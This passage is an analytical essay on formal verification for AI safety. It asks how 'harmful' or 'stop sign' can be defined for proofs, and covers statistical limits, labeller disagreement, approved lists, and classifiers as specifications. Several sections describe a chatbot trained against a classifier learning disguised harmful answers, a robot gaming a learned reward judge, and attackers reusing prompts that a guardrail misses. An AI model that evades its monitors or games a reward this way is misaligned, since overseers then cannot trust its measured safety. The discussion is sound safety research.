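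Geng and colleagues suggest that a pattern covering an entire class could serve as a definition that a machine can check. But the pattern comes from the network we want to verify. If the network's neurons respond the same way to a poster of a stop sign as to a real one, the definition will include the poster.

It is even less clear how to draw a region around a text. Deleting the first word of "Never mix these two cleaning products" turns a warning into a dangerous instruction, while a complete rewrite could leave the meaning unchanged. The region should contain texts with the same meaning, but "same meaning" has no accepted formal definition either.

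### What random trials can establish

We can also use statistics to draw conclusions about cases outside the list. Suppose we choose 3,000 prompts at random from those that users send to a chatbot, and people find nothing harmful in the answers. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 0.1%. We can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

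More generally, n trials without a failure give an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate. To support a limit of one in a billion, we would need about 3 billion trials.

This reasoning requires no assumptions about how the chatbot works, and it applies to prompts that nobody has labelled. But it allows some failures. If the chatbot answers 10 million prompts a day, a failure rate just below 0.1% would mean almost 10,000 harmful answers a day.

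The limit also applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as those in the trials. If users' habits change, but no prompt becomes more than k times as likely as before, the failure rate can grow by at most a factor of k. With k = 5, for example, the limit rises from 0.1% to 0.5%.

Someone who chooses prompts deliberately can make k enormous. Suppose the chatbot fails on only one in 100,000 of the prompts that users send. It would pass 3,000 random trials about 97% of the time. But an attacker who finds one of the failing prompts can send it repeatedly, for a failure rate of 100%. The original limit is still correct for ordinary users, but it doesn't apply to the attacker.

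A company could run the trials on prompts written by people it hires to attack the chatbot. The limit would then apply to attackers who choose prompts the way these people do, but not to someone who invents a new trick.

Random examples can also help us choose a general definition, if we assume that the right one is fairly short. Suppose it can be written in a million bits and the labels contain no mistakes. By a standard result in learning theory, if a definition of this length matches the labels of about 690 million randomly chosen examples, we can be 95% confident that it is wrong about fewer than 0.1% of inputs drawn in the same way. The assumption about length rules out most of the 2^(N−n) labellings. For comparison, *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) provides 333,963 safety labels for 99,734 different pairs of questions and answers. Classifiers trained on such datasets often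 do better than this calculation suggests, but the evidence comes from testing them.

Some researchers think that specific datasets don't belong in theorems about AI safety. In a forum thread about *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a transcript of a September 2021 conversation, one of them told a critic that it was a straw man to suppose anyone wanted to prove such theorems. The commenter said the aim was to build a theory on general assumptions, such as that humans are approximately rational, and combine it with experiments. The critic replied that realistic assumptions about humans, who are often biased, are very hard to formalise.

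The commenter has a point, since the most useful theorems about data usually don't mention a particular dataset. The 3/n limit holds for any random sample, and we need a specific sample only when we apply the limit. But someone then still has to decide which answers in that sample are harmful.

### How far do labellers agree?

In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), two people judged whether 1,050 chatbot answers complied with a malicious request. They gave the same label to 92.57% of the answers, but most of the answers were harmless, so the two would often have agreed by chance.

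One labeller marked 161 answers as harmful and the other marked 103. If they had assigned these labels at random, they would have agreed on about 78% of the answers. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

> κ = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.926 − 0.779) / (1 − 0.779) ≈ 0.66.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

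These figures imply that, of the 171 answers that at least one labeller marked as harmful, both labellers marked only 93. A list of harmful answers would therefore depend heavily on who wrote it.

Disagreement of this size affects the statistical limit less. By the stricter standard, that of the labeller who marked 161 answers, the other labeller recognised 58% of the failures. If someone who recognises 58% of failures finds none in 3,000 trials, the limit rises from 0.1% to only about 0.17%.

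Labellers agree much more on some datasets than on others. BeaverTails labellers checked each question and answer against 14 categories of harm. *Guarding with Judgment* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave labellers written rules and asked them to choose between allowing a request or answer, adding a warning, asking for more information, and refusing. *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) selected prompts because they were difficult for classifiers. *DisaBench* (2026) covers harms to disabled people.

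| Dataset | What people judged | Same label | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues | Whether an answer complies with a malicious request | 92.6% | 0.66 |
| He and colleagues | Which of four actions to take | 85.5% | 0.76 |
| Ji and colleagues | Whether a question and answer are safe | 81.7% | – |
| *DisaBench* | Whether an answer is harmful | 72.8% | 0.31 |
| Ferrao and colleagues | Whether a difficult prompt is harmful | – | 0.55 |

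The labellers with written rules have the highest kappa, which suggests that rules help people agree, although the tasks differ too much for a firm comparison. People find it harder to say which of two answers is less harmful. The BeaverTails workers agreed on this only 60.91% of the time, and guessing would have given about 50%.

In *DisaBench*, agreement between labellers (kappa) was just 0.18 for erasure, the concept that Liu and colleagues tried to define, and 0.09 for pity. The two labellers disagreed about 143 of the 525 answers, more than a quarter, and a fifth rater alone decided that 57 of these were harmful and 86 were not.

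Ferrao and colleagues relabelled prompts from an existing labelled dataset, and their labels matched the original ones for only 72% of the prompts. The two sets of labels contradict each other, so a proof couldn't use both as axioms about the same predicate.

Using more labellers doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports ratings from 104 people on each of 350 conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot. A safety expert also labelled each conversation. The expert label differed from the majority view in 34% of cases, mostly because the expert label was "unsafe" where the majority's was "safe". A crowd of this size gives a stable majority, but it can't show whether the majority or the expert is right.

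Experts also disagree with each other. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI answers to messages about mental health. Their agreement was between 0.087 and 0.295 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and researchers usually want at least 0.4. The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers on suicide and self-harm.

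In interviews, the psychiatrists explained their ratings by describing different clinical philosophies. One put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third emphasised the person's culture. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging the scores produces a compromise that may not match anyone's view. Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common each view is, but their disagreement shows that training and shared instructions don't guarantee agreement.

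Labels are probably more reliable in clear cases. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 Americans rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The prompts ranged from benign to clearly harmful, and the raters disagreed most about those from the middle of the range to fairly near the harmful end. Raters would agree more on a dataset of only obvious examples, but it would give less guidance on the cases where people most need a definition.

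*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) distinguishes three causes of disagreement between labellers. They may misunderstand the task, which better training could fix. The instructions may be ambiguous, for instance if they prohibit "offensive language" without explaining whether a teacher may quote it. Or the labellers may have different values, in which case someone has to decide whose values to use. Oesterling and colleagues note that clarifying an ambiguous rule often also requires choosing between values. Majority voting, the usual way to settle disagreements, treats all three causes alike.

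### Official lists of dangerous things

Governments often define danger by listing examples. The United States has a list of "select agents", dozens of pathogens and toxins that laboratories need permission to possess. Officials use judgement to decide what goes on the list, but an inspector can apply it without knowing what makes a pathogen dangerous.

A dispute about DNA synthesis machines shows how such lists might work in a proof. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had suggested using formal verification to make these machines safe. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objected that the most serious threats from AI are too complex to model. One of Dickson's examples was working out whether a given DNA or RNA sequence could harm people.

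Omohundro replied that they had not proposed a machine that could work this out. Instead, an official body would decide which sequences were safe and give each one a digital signature, and the machine would refuse to make anything without a valid signature. We can define this formally:

> Approved(s) is true if the sequence s has a valid signature.

The people who sign the sequences still use their judgement, but the proof only has to show that the machine checks the signature and that nobody can bypass the check.

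Dalrymple and colleagues give a slightly different example, a synthesis machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This requires a list of banned sequences instead of approved ones. To conclude that the machine is safe, we would need the bridge premise that every dangerous sequence is on the banned list, which is a claim about a vast number of sequences that nobody has examined. With an approved list, the bridge premise is that every sequence on the list is safe. Experts can examine each of these, although they may still make mistakes. Goodman's problem doesn't arise for an approved list, because the machine makes only the sequences on it, so nobody has to generalise from the list to other sequences.

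With an approved list, the machine also refuses many harmless sequences. Scientists often need new ones, so the official body would have to keep deciding whether unfamiliar sequences are dangerous, which is the problem Dickson raised. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk about the "guaranteed safe AI" framework, similarly argues that the framework moves the problem around without solving it. That is partly true here, but moving the problem can still help. Judging one sequence at a time is easier than defining danger for all possible sequences, and an attacker can't get around an approved list by slightly changing a banned sequence.

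Dickson also doubts that anyone can prove much about how machines behave in the physical world. The signature scheme needs a proof of this kind, because someone with access to the machine could try to tamper with it.

A list of approved answers could work for some chatbots. A bank could have its staff read and approve 500 answers, and prove that its chatbot never sends anything else. But an answer such as "Yes, that's fine" may be harmless after one question and disastrous after another. The staff would have to approve each answer together with the questions it may follow, and they couldn't list all of those questions in advance because customers can ask whatever they like.

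## Can a trained classifier serve as the definition?

The bank's staff can't approve every answer to every question in advance, but a trained classifier can label any text, including text that nobody has written before. A classifier is a neural network that sorts inputs into categories. Developers train it on labelled examples, and it generalises from them to new cases.

As with stop signs, a trained classifier g is an exact function, so we can stipulate that Harmful(y) is true whenever g(y) = "yes", and write the specification for a language model M as:

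> for every prompt x, the probability that M generates an answer y with g(y) = "yes" is at most ε.

Every term now has a formal definition, and g settles the borderline cases. A regulator could publish g's weights and require every developer to use them. The kilogram is a precedent for this kind of definition. Until 2019, it was defined as the mass of a particular metal cylinder in a vault near Paris, and nobody had to explain what made the cylinder correct.

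The comparison isn't perfect, because a classifier of harm has to match a concept people already have. If g flagged a leaflet warning about a poison, most people would say g was wrong, not that the leaflet was harmful.

### A network inside the specification

Xie and colleagues turned this idea into a method called neuro-symbolic verification, which combines neural networks with logic. It uses a specification network to represent a concept in a specification. In their main example, they want to verify a network, f, that chooses between "left", "right", "accelerate" and "decelerate" for a self-driving car. The specification network, g, only has to recognise stop signs.

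They write specifications in an "assertion language" with three parts. A pre-condition restricts the inputs, a list of assignments gives a name to each network's output, and a post-condition says how the outputs must be related. For the stop sign, these are:

> Pre-condition: x₁ = x₂
>
> Assignments: y₁ = f(x₁) and y₂ = g(x₂)
>
> Post-condition: if y₂ = "yes", then y₁ = "decelerate"

The pre-condition ensures that both networks receive the same image. A specification can also include several specification networks or use one network more than once.

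To check a specification, Xie and colleagues translate both networks into arithmetic. Each neuron gets a variable for its output. For example, if a neuron has inputs a and b with weights 2 and −3, its output is 2a − 3b when that number is positive and 0 otherwise. A whole network becomes a long list of such conditions.

They combine the lists for f and g and add the condition that g answers "yes" and f answers something other than "decelerate", which is the opposite of what they want to prove. A solver then searches for numbers that meet every condition. If it finds some, those numbers include an image that violates the specification. If it proves that none exist, the specification holds for every image.

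They used an existing solver, Marabou. Its standard version accepted only one network at a time, so they extended its input language and added a way to track which variables belong to which network. The core of the program needed no substantial changes, because the solver processes g as additional arithmetic. Any future improvement in verifying ordinary networks should therefore help with specification networks too.

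### Traffic signs and digits

Xie and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits and on ten types of German traffic sign. They tried to prove three properties:

- If g recognises an image as a particular digit or sign, f gives the same answer.
- If an image resembles the training data, f classifies it with high confidence.
- Two networks give almost the same output for every image.

The networks were tiny. For the first property, the traffic-sign images measured 16 by 16 pixels. The network f had three hidden layers of 12 neurons each and about 3,900 weights, while g had three hidden layers of 5 neurons each and about 1,300 weights. Each hidden neuron's output is either zero or positive, so the 51 hidden neurons could in principle produce 2⁵¹ combinations, or about two quadrillion. A solver can rule out most of these without examining them one by one, but the number of combinations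 doubles with every extra neuron.

The solver had 30 minutes for each of the 2,200 verification tasks. For the digits, it ran out of time on one task and found a counterexample in all the others. For the traffic signs, it proved the first property for every network (50 proofs) and found counterexamples to the other two properties every time. In total, about 98% of the tasks ended with a counterexample. This isn't surprising, since Xie and colleagues hadn't trained the networks to satisfy the properties.

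The 50 proofs are harder to explain. The first property covers every possible image, including random noise, and we would expect two separately trained networks to give conflicting outputs for some of these, as they did for the digits. Xie and colleagues think the proofs succeeded because the traffic-sign images have low resolution. Alternatively, some of the specification networks may never have output "yes" for any image, which would make the property vacuously true. The paper doesn't report how accurate these networks were.

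The second property depends on whether an image resembles the training data, which has no formal definition either. Xie and colleagues used an autoencoder as the specification network. It compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. Autoencoders usually reconstruct familiar kinds of image well and unfamiliar ones badly, so an image x counts as familiar if its reconstruction g(x) differs from x by at most a small amount.

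Without this condition, the counterexamples for the digits were often random noise, and none looked like a real digit. Adding it made them much more meaningful. This helps engineers who want to fix a network, because a mistake on something that looks like a 7 matters more than a mistake on noise.

### Choosing a specification network

If f and g were trained on the same photographs and none showed snow, both might miss snow-covered signs, and the specification would hold even though the car didn't brake. Xie and colleagues say engineers should avoid such shared errors by training g on different data from f, preferably with a different architecture and training settings. This makes shared errors less likely but doesn't rule them out, since the people who collected the second set of photographs may also have avoided going out in snow.

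They suggest that researchers and companies could share specification networks in public repositories. Regulators or inspection bodies such as Germany's TÜV could also issue them. With an official network, every manufacturer would have to meet the same standard, and experts could examine the network more thoroughly than any one company would. But a mistake in it would affect every manufacturer.

Verification tools are also becoming better suited to specifications with several networks. VNN-LIB, the standard language for describing verification problems, originally assumed a single network. Engineers had to merge f and g into one file, so the file they verified was not the one that ran in the car. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version that allows several networks in one problem. The new version also requires engineers to state whether the solver may treat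 a network as calculating with exact real numbers, even though computers round them.

Some specifications contain networks that need no training. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) uses auxiliary networks to compare a network's answers to several inputs, which is useful for checking fairness. These auxiliary networks capture the intended conditions exactly, so they cannot have learned the wrong concept. But this only works for conditions that someone can already define.

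### Borrowing concepts from another model

Training a separate network for every concept takes a lot of work. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) instead uses CLIP, an existing model trained on images and their captions. CLIP scores how well an image matches a piece of text, so one can write specifications such as "if the network classifies an image as a truck, the image matches 'wheels' better than 'ears'".

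They applied this to a network that sorts images into ten classes, such as trucks, cars and planes. They used 18 attributes to produce 522 comparisons like the one between wheels and ears. To keep the proofs manageable, they verified only the network's last layer, which turns a 512-number summary of the image into a score for each class. They also trained a simple conversion from these summaries to the ones CLIP uses. Each check then took at most a few seconds.

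The conversion weakens the independence that Xie and colleagues recommend, because it starts from the summary made by the network under test. In one case, CLIP correctly classified an image of a plane, but the network under test classified it as a ship. When Mangal and colleagues converted that network's summary and gave it to CLIP, CLIP also classified the image as a ship, so the concept reproduced the error it was supposed to reveal.

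The properties also held only in small regions around the examples, some of which contained just one point. Mangal and colleagues say that their proofs are sound only relative to CLIP's interpretation of the concepts. They tested this interpretation by measuring how often pictures of trucks met the conditions that trucks should meet. The results were mostly good, except for comparisons involving the concept "text".

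Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, point out that CLIP can be imprecise about concepts that look similar, such as "circle" and "octagon". This would be a serious problem for stop signs. They also think that training separate networks, as Xie and colleagues did, takes too much effort. Their proposal is to attach small classifiers for "red" and "octagonal" to the inner layers of the network under test, and then search for images that break the rule:

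> if x is red and x is octagonal, then x is a stop sign.

An image that breaks the rule reveals an inconsistency in the network, even if the image is unlabelled. But the rule can't detect every error. If the network fails to recognise a snow-covered sign as either octagonal or a stop sign, its answers are consistent but wrong. The proposal also gives up almost all of the independence between f and g to reduce the resources needed for training.

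In other work, a classifier supplies the meaning of a concept in rules that otherwise look completely formal. *RepV* (2025) checks driving plans against rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. One rule is that whenever there is a stop sign, the car must eventually stop. "Stop sign" is a yes-or-no symbol in this rule, and a perception program determines whether it is true. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) similarly requires the controller to choose a right turn if the image indicates one. It expresses such requirements using a network's learned compact code for images.

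### Learned concepts in "guaranteed safe AI"

Specification networks belong at Level 4 on the scale of safety specifications by Dalrymple and colleagues. Specifications at this level combine logic with learned concepts. At Level 2, a black-box AI system interprets a specification written entirely in ordinary language.

A household robot shows the difference. At Level 2, its developer could give a language model the sentence "Don't hurt anyone" and ask whether each of the robot's plans complies. At Level 4, the developer could write:

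> for every camera image x, if Person(x), then the robot's speed is at most 0.5 metres per second.

In this formula, Person is a trained classifier. Anyone can read the formula and object that 0.5 is too fast, and engineers know that Person is the part they need to test. If the rule were written in ordinary language, the model might apply a different speed limit to each plan, and nobody would know what the limit was.

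The advantage is smaller for harmful text. In the specification "M never outputs y with g(y) = 'yes'", almost all the meaning is in g, and the logic adds little more than "never". This is technically Level 4, but in practice it is close to asking a black box whether the text is harmful. To gain more from the logic, we would have to break harm into narrower concepts and state how they combine.

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (2026) takes a more cautious approach to checking text from language models. It gives formal guarantees only for conditions that a computer can decide exactly, and uses partly learned methods to catch problems of meaning, such as unsupported claims. A harmful statement would usually be a problem of meaning, so the guarantees would not cover it.

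Dalrymple and colleagues also warn about Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A stand-in for harm may match people's judgements well in normal situations and still fail when an AI system optimises for it. Suppose g correctly classifies 99% of a chatbot's current answers. If the developer then trains the chatbot until g flags nothing, the chatbot may learn to avoid harm or to phrase harmful answers in ways that g misses. The 99% figure was measured on the old answers, so we can't use it to determine which has happened.

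### Classifiers for harmful text

Companies already use classifiers as working definitions of harmful text. A guardrail classifier screens users' messages to a chatbot, or the chatbot's answers, and flags those that break the company's policy. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) describes the two main kinds.

One kind of classifier learns the policy during training. The company writes its rules, collects or generates examples of texts that follow and break them, and trains a small model on these examples. The resulting classifier is fast and cheap to run. According to Mazza and Levi, such classifiers can match much larger models on a single, well-defined rule, but become less accurate when a policy combines many conditions and exceptions. If the company changes a rule, it must retrain the classifier.

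The other kind of classifier reads the policy each time it judges a text, so the company can change its definition of harm by editing a sentence. Small models of this kind struggle with complicated policies. The largest models do better, but they are expensive and may give different verdicts when they judge the same text twice.

This inconsistency matters because a predicate has to give one answer for each text. We could remove it by defining Harmful(y) as the model's most likely verdict, or by fixing the random numbers the model uses. The definition would still depend on the model as well as the policy. Two models can interpret the same sentence differently, so a theorem about one would not automatically apply after the company switched to the other.

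Mazza and Levi's own system, SCOPE, turns a written policy into a program in which small language models answer narrow questions and ordinary code combines the answers. For example, if a customer-service chatbot must transfer the customer to a human after two complaints, a model could judge whether each message is a complaint, and the code could count the complaints. The model then doesn't have to count, which it might do wrong, and the program keeps a record of which answer led to each verdict.

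To improve the program, AI systems search for cases where it departs from the policy. A stronger model labels these cases, and another AI system revises the questions or the code. Mazza and Levi tested SCOPE on four tasks, each with 163 to 371 examples. It had the highest average accuracy of the methods they compared, and its verdicts were much more stable than those of large reasoning models.

These programs come close to what Dalrymple and colleagues describe at Level 4, since people can read the logic and test each learned concept separately. But the tasks concern particular company policies, which are probably easier to break into narrow questions than harm is. The stronger model also supplies most of the labels, so the program can reproduce that model's misreadings of the policy. Mazza and Levi acknowledge that relying on a strong model instead of a solver gives up formal guarantees.

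### False refusals and missed cases

Every guardrail classifier has to balance false refusals, where it blocks a harmless text, against missed cases, where it lets a harmful one through. Most classifiers give each text a score, and the company chooses a threshold above which texts are blocked. A lower threshold means fewer missed cases but more false refusals.

Harmful texts are usually rare, so even a low rate of false refusals can produce many of them. Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. A classifier that catches 95% of the harmful answers and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones would miss 50 harmful answers and block 4,995 harmless ones. About 84% of the answers it blocked would be harmless. (These figures are invented, but the calculation works the same way for any classifier.)

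A company that counts false refusals is comparing the classifier g with some other standard, usually human labels, so it is treating g as a detector of harm rather than as the definition.

Good test results can also hide gaps. Kezins and Ekka (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, tried to prove that guardrail classifiers catch all harmful prompts of a certain kind. They couldn't define that kind by its wording, because "harmful behavior" has no natural specification at the level of words. Instead, they used the list of numbers that represents a prompt inside a classifier just before it gives a verdict. They drew a region around the numbers for known harmful prompts and checked whether the classifier would flag every point inside it.

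The check is quick because it needs only the point with the lowest score. Suppose a classifier represents each prompt by two numbers, a and b, and flags it if 2a − b is positive. Two harmful prompts at (1, 0) and (3, 4) both score 2, so the classifier flags them. The smallest rectangle that contains both points has its lowest score, −2, at the corner (1, 4), so the classifier would not flag a prompt there.

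Kezins and Ekka trained three classifiers to detect toxic language, the largest based on a model with 8 billion parameters. All three did well on the usual tests, but every rectangular region contained points that the classifier would not flag. This doesn't mean that the classifiers miss real harmful prompts. In the example, there may be no prompt at (1, 4), or the prompts there may be harmless, because the rectangle is a stand-in for "harmful prompts of this kind" and may represent them poorly.

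### Do language models have a single concept of harm?

A classifier would be a more promising definition if harmful texts shared something it could learn. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of this inside language models.

They collected harmful responses from each model and estimated how much each weight contributed to them. They then set the weights that contributed most to zero, except any that were important for ordinary tasks. The zeroed weights made up only about 0.0005–0.001% of the total, or 40,000–80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion.

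The models then produced far fewer harmful responses, even when the researchers had disabled their ability to refuse. Removing a comparable set of random weights didn't have this effect. Performance on ordinary tasks stayed largely the same, with the biggest drop in following instructions.

Orgad and colleagues found that the weights for different kinds of harm overlapped substantially, but that hardly any of them were also used for answering trivia questions. Removing the weights they had identified using only responses about malware also reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm.

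The shared weights are for producing harmful text, whereas a definition has to identify it, so they are only weak evidence that "harmful" is one concept a network can learn. Orgad and colleagues found that the weights for producing, refusing, explaining and detecting harm were mostly different. After they removed the weights for producing harmful responses, the models could still detect harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them.

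Two papers from 2025, cited by Orgad and colleagues, are more relevant to recognition. They found that models represent harmfulness and refusal along different "directions", meaning different weighted sums of the numbers inside the network. A weighted sum for harmfulness could serve as a simple classifier. It might also help with Dalrymple and colleagues' idea of a chatbot that never gives advice it "believes" to be harmful, although a number that tends to be high for harmful requests isn't necessarily a belief about harm.

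The shared mechanism also seems to come largely from safety training. In models without such training, Orgad and colleagues were less able to remove harmful responses without damaging other abilities. In one model they followed through successive stages of training, the separation between the two became much clearer once developers trained it to prefer acceptable responses over unacceptable ones. The different kinds of harm may therefore have in common that developers trained the model to avoid them all. A model trained to refuse questions about gardening might develop a similar mechanism for gardening, even though gardening is harmless.

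This explanation fits one side effect of removing the weights. After Orgad and colleagues did so, the models refused harmless requests for financial advice more often, and financial advice is close to some of the subjects that models learn to refuse. The experiments also started from existing lists of harmful requests. A classifier scored each response from 0 to 1 according to how willingly and specifically it answered the request. The scores therefore measure compliance with requests that people had already judged harmful, most of which were probably clear cases.

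Even within the same study, bad behaviour had more than one source. Training a model to give bad medical advice can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects too, which is called emergent misalignment. Orgad and colleagues found a small set of weights that contributed to this, but removing the weights for harmful responses didn't prevent it. Most people would consider bad medical advice harmful, so a single mechanism for harm should arguably have covered both kinds of behaviour.

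The results suggest that a network can learn to treat many kinds of harm alike, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to train a classifier. They don't show that every network would learn the same concept. Two companies with different rules about adult content could each train a model that uses one mechanism for many kinds of harm, and the two mechanisms would respond to different texts.

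## What does a proof that relies on a classifier establish?

Suppose we have proved the specification that Xie and colleagues wrote for stop signs: whenever a classifier, g, answers "yes", a car's controller, f, brakes. Let S mean that a stop sign is visible. We have proved that g implies braking, but we wanted to know that S implies braking. The missing step is the bridge premise:

> for every image x, if S is true of x, then g(x) = "yes".

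A verifier can't check this premise, because S has no formal definition. If we had a definition a verifier could use, we could have put it in the specification and left out g. So we still have the original problem, now about g instead of f.

The premise is false only if g misses a real stop sign. If g mistakes a red balloon for a stop sign, the theorem requires f to brake for the balloon. That could cause a rear-end collision, but it doesn't make the car drive past a real sign.

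### How much do missed signs matter?

The premise is almost certainly false, since no classifier recognises every stop sign, but the theorem is still useful if g misses very few. According to the theorem, if f doesn't brake, g must have answered "no". Every image in which the car fails to brake for a sign is therefore an image in which g missed the sign, so:

> P(S and no brake) ≤ P(S and not g) = P(S) × P(not g | S).

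These are probabilities for a randomly chosen frame from the car's camera, and P(not g | S) is g's miss rate. If signs are visible in 1% of frames and g misses 2% of those frames, the limit is 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, or 1 frame in 5,000. At 30 frames per second, that could mean one unprotected frame about every three minutes.

How dangerous this is depends on which frames g misses. Suppose each sign stays in view for 100 frames. If g misses each sign in only two frames, while the sign is still far away, the car can still stop in time. But g might instead recognise 49 signs in every frame and miss the fiftieth completely because it is covered in snow. The miss rate per frame is 2% in both cases, so engineers also need to know how often g misses a sign altogether.

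The numbers in the proof's inequality come from tests. Engineers have to estimate the miss rate by testing g on images that people have labelled. If g recognises the sign in all of 3,000 randomly chosen frames that contain one, the 3/n limit puts its miss rate below about 0.1%, so at most about 1 frame in 100,000 is unprotected.

### Getting the theorem for free

The inequality doesn't depend on how hard the theorem was to prove. An engineer could install g in the car and add a line of code that brakes whenever g answers "yes". The theorem would then be easy to prove, whatever f does. Proving the theorem for f alone removes the need to run g in the car, but it doesn't give a better limit on missed signs.

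Text filters usually work like the extra line of code. If a company discards every answer that g flags and generates another, it can prove in one step that users never receive an answer that is harmful according to g. Suppose 10% of a model's answers to some difficult prompts are harmful, and g flags 95% of these and 0.5% of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 answers, 50 harmful and 8,955 harmless ones get through, so about 0.56% of the answers that users see are harmful. The filter makes harmful answers 18 times rarer, which is very useful, but the theorem proves only that g flags none of the answers users see.

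*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) presents a more sophisticated system with a similar weakness. The system divides an answer into "claims", which are roughly sentences, and a guardrail classifier scores the text after each one. If the text scores as too unsafe, the system rewrites the latest claim. Kang and colleagues then use a sample of prompts to calculate an upper limit on the "safety risk" of the answers, at a chosen confidence level.

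The paper defines safety risk as 1 minus the classifier's score for "safe", and it uses the same classifier to steer the answers. If the classifier mistakenly scores a harmful answer as safe, that answer's safety risk is low by definition. In the paper's experiments, every certified setting stayed below a risk limit of 0.10, and the paper's system had the lowest risk of the six methods compared. We would need a different judge to find out how many of the answers were harmful.

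### When both networks miss the same signs

The limit of 1 frame in 5,000 assumes the worst about f, namely that it never brakes for a sign that g misses. The exact figure is:

> P(S and no brake) = P(S) × P(not g | S) × P(no brake | S and not g).

If f brakes for half of the signs that g misses, the car is unprotected in only 1 frame in 10,000. But if f and g fail on the same signs, as they might if neither was trained on images with snow, the last factor will be close to 1. We can't tell from the theorem which case holds, because it doesn't cover images where g outputs "no".

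Shared errors matter even more when engineers rely on two detectors to back each other up. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two redundant components fail independently, each at most once in n cases, both fail together at most once in n² cases. Suppose a car brakes when either of two detectors recognises a sign, and each misses 2% of signs. If their errors are independent, both miss only 0.04% of signs, and the car is unprotected in 1 frame in 250,000. If they miss exactly the same signs, the second detector adds nothing, and the car is still unprotected in 1 frame in 5,000.

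Engineers can test whether the two detectors' errors are independent by showing the second detector signs that the first one missed. If the errors are independent, the second should miss about 4 out of 200. If it misses 150, multiplying the two miss rates would greatly underestimate how often both detectors miss the same sign.

### Who verifies the classifier?

We could try to verify g as well as test it, but we would need another specification. Suppose we train a third network, h, to recognise stop signs, and prove that g outputs "yes" whenever h does. Then f brakes whenever h outputs "yes", so P(S and not h) also limits how often the car fails to brake for a sign. But h misses every sign that g misses, so this limit can't be lower than the one we already had. Adding a fourth network would have the same problem.

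The chain has to end with something other than a classifier. Kezins and Ekka ended it with labelled examples. They drew their regions around toxic prompts, which they described as the "empirical definition" of harmful behaviour.

Kezins and Ekka also tested that definition by building regions from 9,900 toxic prompts and checking whether they contained another 100. For the largest classifier, a single rectangular region contained only 23 of those 100. Even if they had proved that this classifier flags everything in the region, the proof wouldn't have covered most toxic prompts. It also wouldn't have covered other kinds of harm, such as encouraging self-harm, because the examples didn't include them.

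They also described the toxic prompts with bell-shaped probability distributions. According to this description, the largest classifier flags 80% of toxic prompts. But they had set its threshold at the lowest score among 100 toxic test prompts. If 20% of toxic prompts scored below that threshold, the chance that all 100 would score at or above it would be 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about one in five billion. The distribution therefore seems to describe toxic prompts poorly, at least for this classifier.

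Some of the prompts that Kezins and Ekka used to build the regions received scores between 0.002 and 0.070, where 1 means certainly toxic. Kezins and Ekka treat these low scores as classifier errors, which is probably right in many cases. But the prompts come from a machine-generated dataset, so some of the labels may be wrong instead. Someone has to read the prompts and judge which is wrong, because a further proof can't settle it.

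### Training a model to satisfy the classifier

A classifier's miss rate may change after it is measured. Training f hardly changes what stop signs look like, so g's miss rate should stay about the same. But a chatbot writes the text that g judges, so training the chatbot to avoid being flagged can raise the miss rate.

For example, suppose that 100 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers are harmful, 90 of them crude and 10 disguised. The classifier g flags 99% of the crude ones and 10% of the disguised ones, so it misses about 10 of the 100, or about 10%. The developer then trains the chatbot until it gives no crude answers, but it now gives 30 disguised ones. The classifier flags 3 of these and misses 27. Anyone who assumed that the miss rate was still 10% would estimate from the 3 flagged answers that 3 or 4 were harmful, when 30 are.

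This is Goodhart's law, and recent experiments show it with learned judges. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, studied Robometer, a model that looks at images of a robot and scores how well it has followed an instruction. They trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer, using Robometer's scores as the reward. The robot's success rate rose by 10 percentage points, from 17% to 27%, but its rate of wrong-drawer failures also rose, from 14% to 25%. When they rewarded the robot for actual success instead, its success rate rose by 14 points and its rate of wrong-drawer failures hardly changed.

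Overall, Robometer scored a random success higher than a random failure 85% of the time. But most failures were attempts that achieved very little, which are easy to recognise. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training that rewards high scores but penalises large changes in behaviour:

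> new probability of an attempt ∝ old probability × e^(r/β),

where r is the attempt's score and a larger β means gentler training. With gentle training, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all attempts. Robometer gave successes an average of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, compared with 0.32 overall, so training made both more common.

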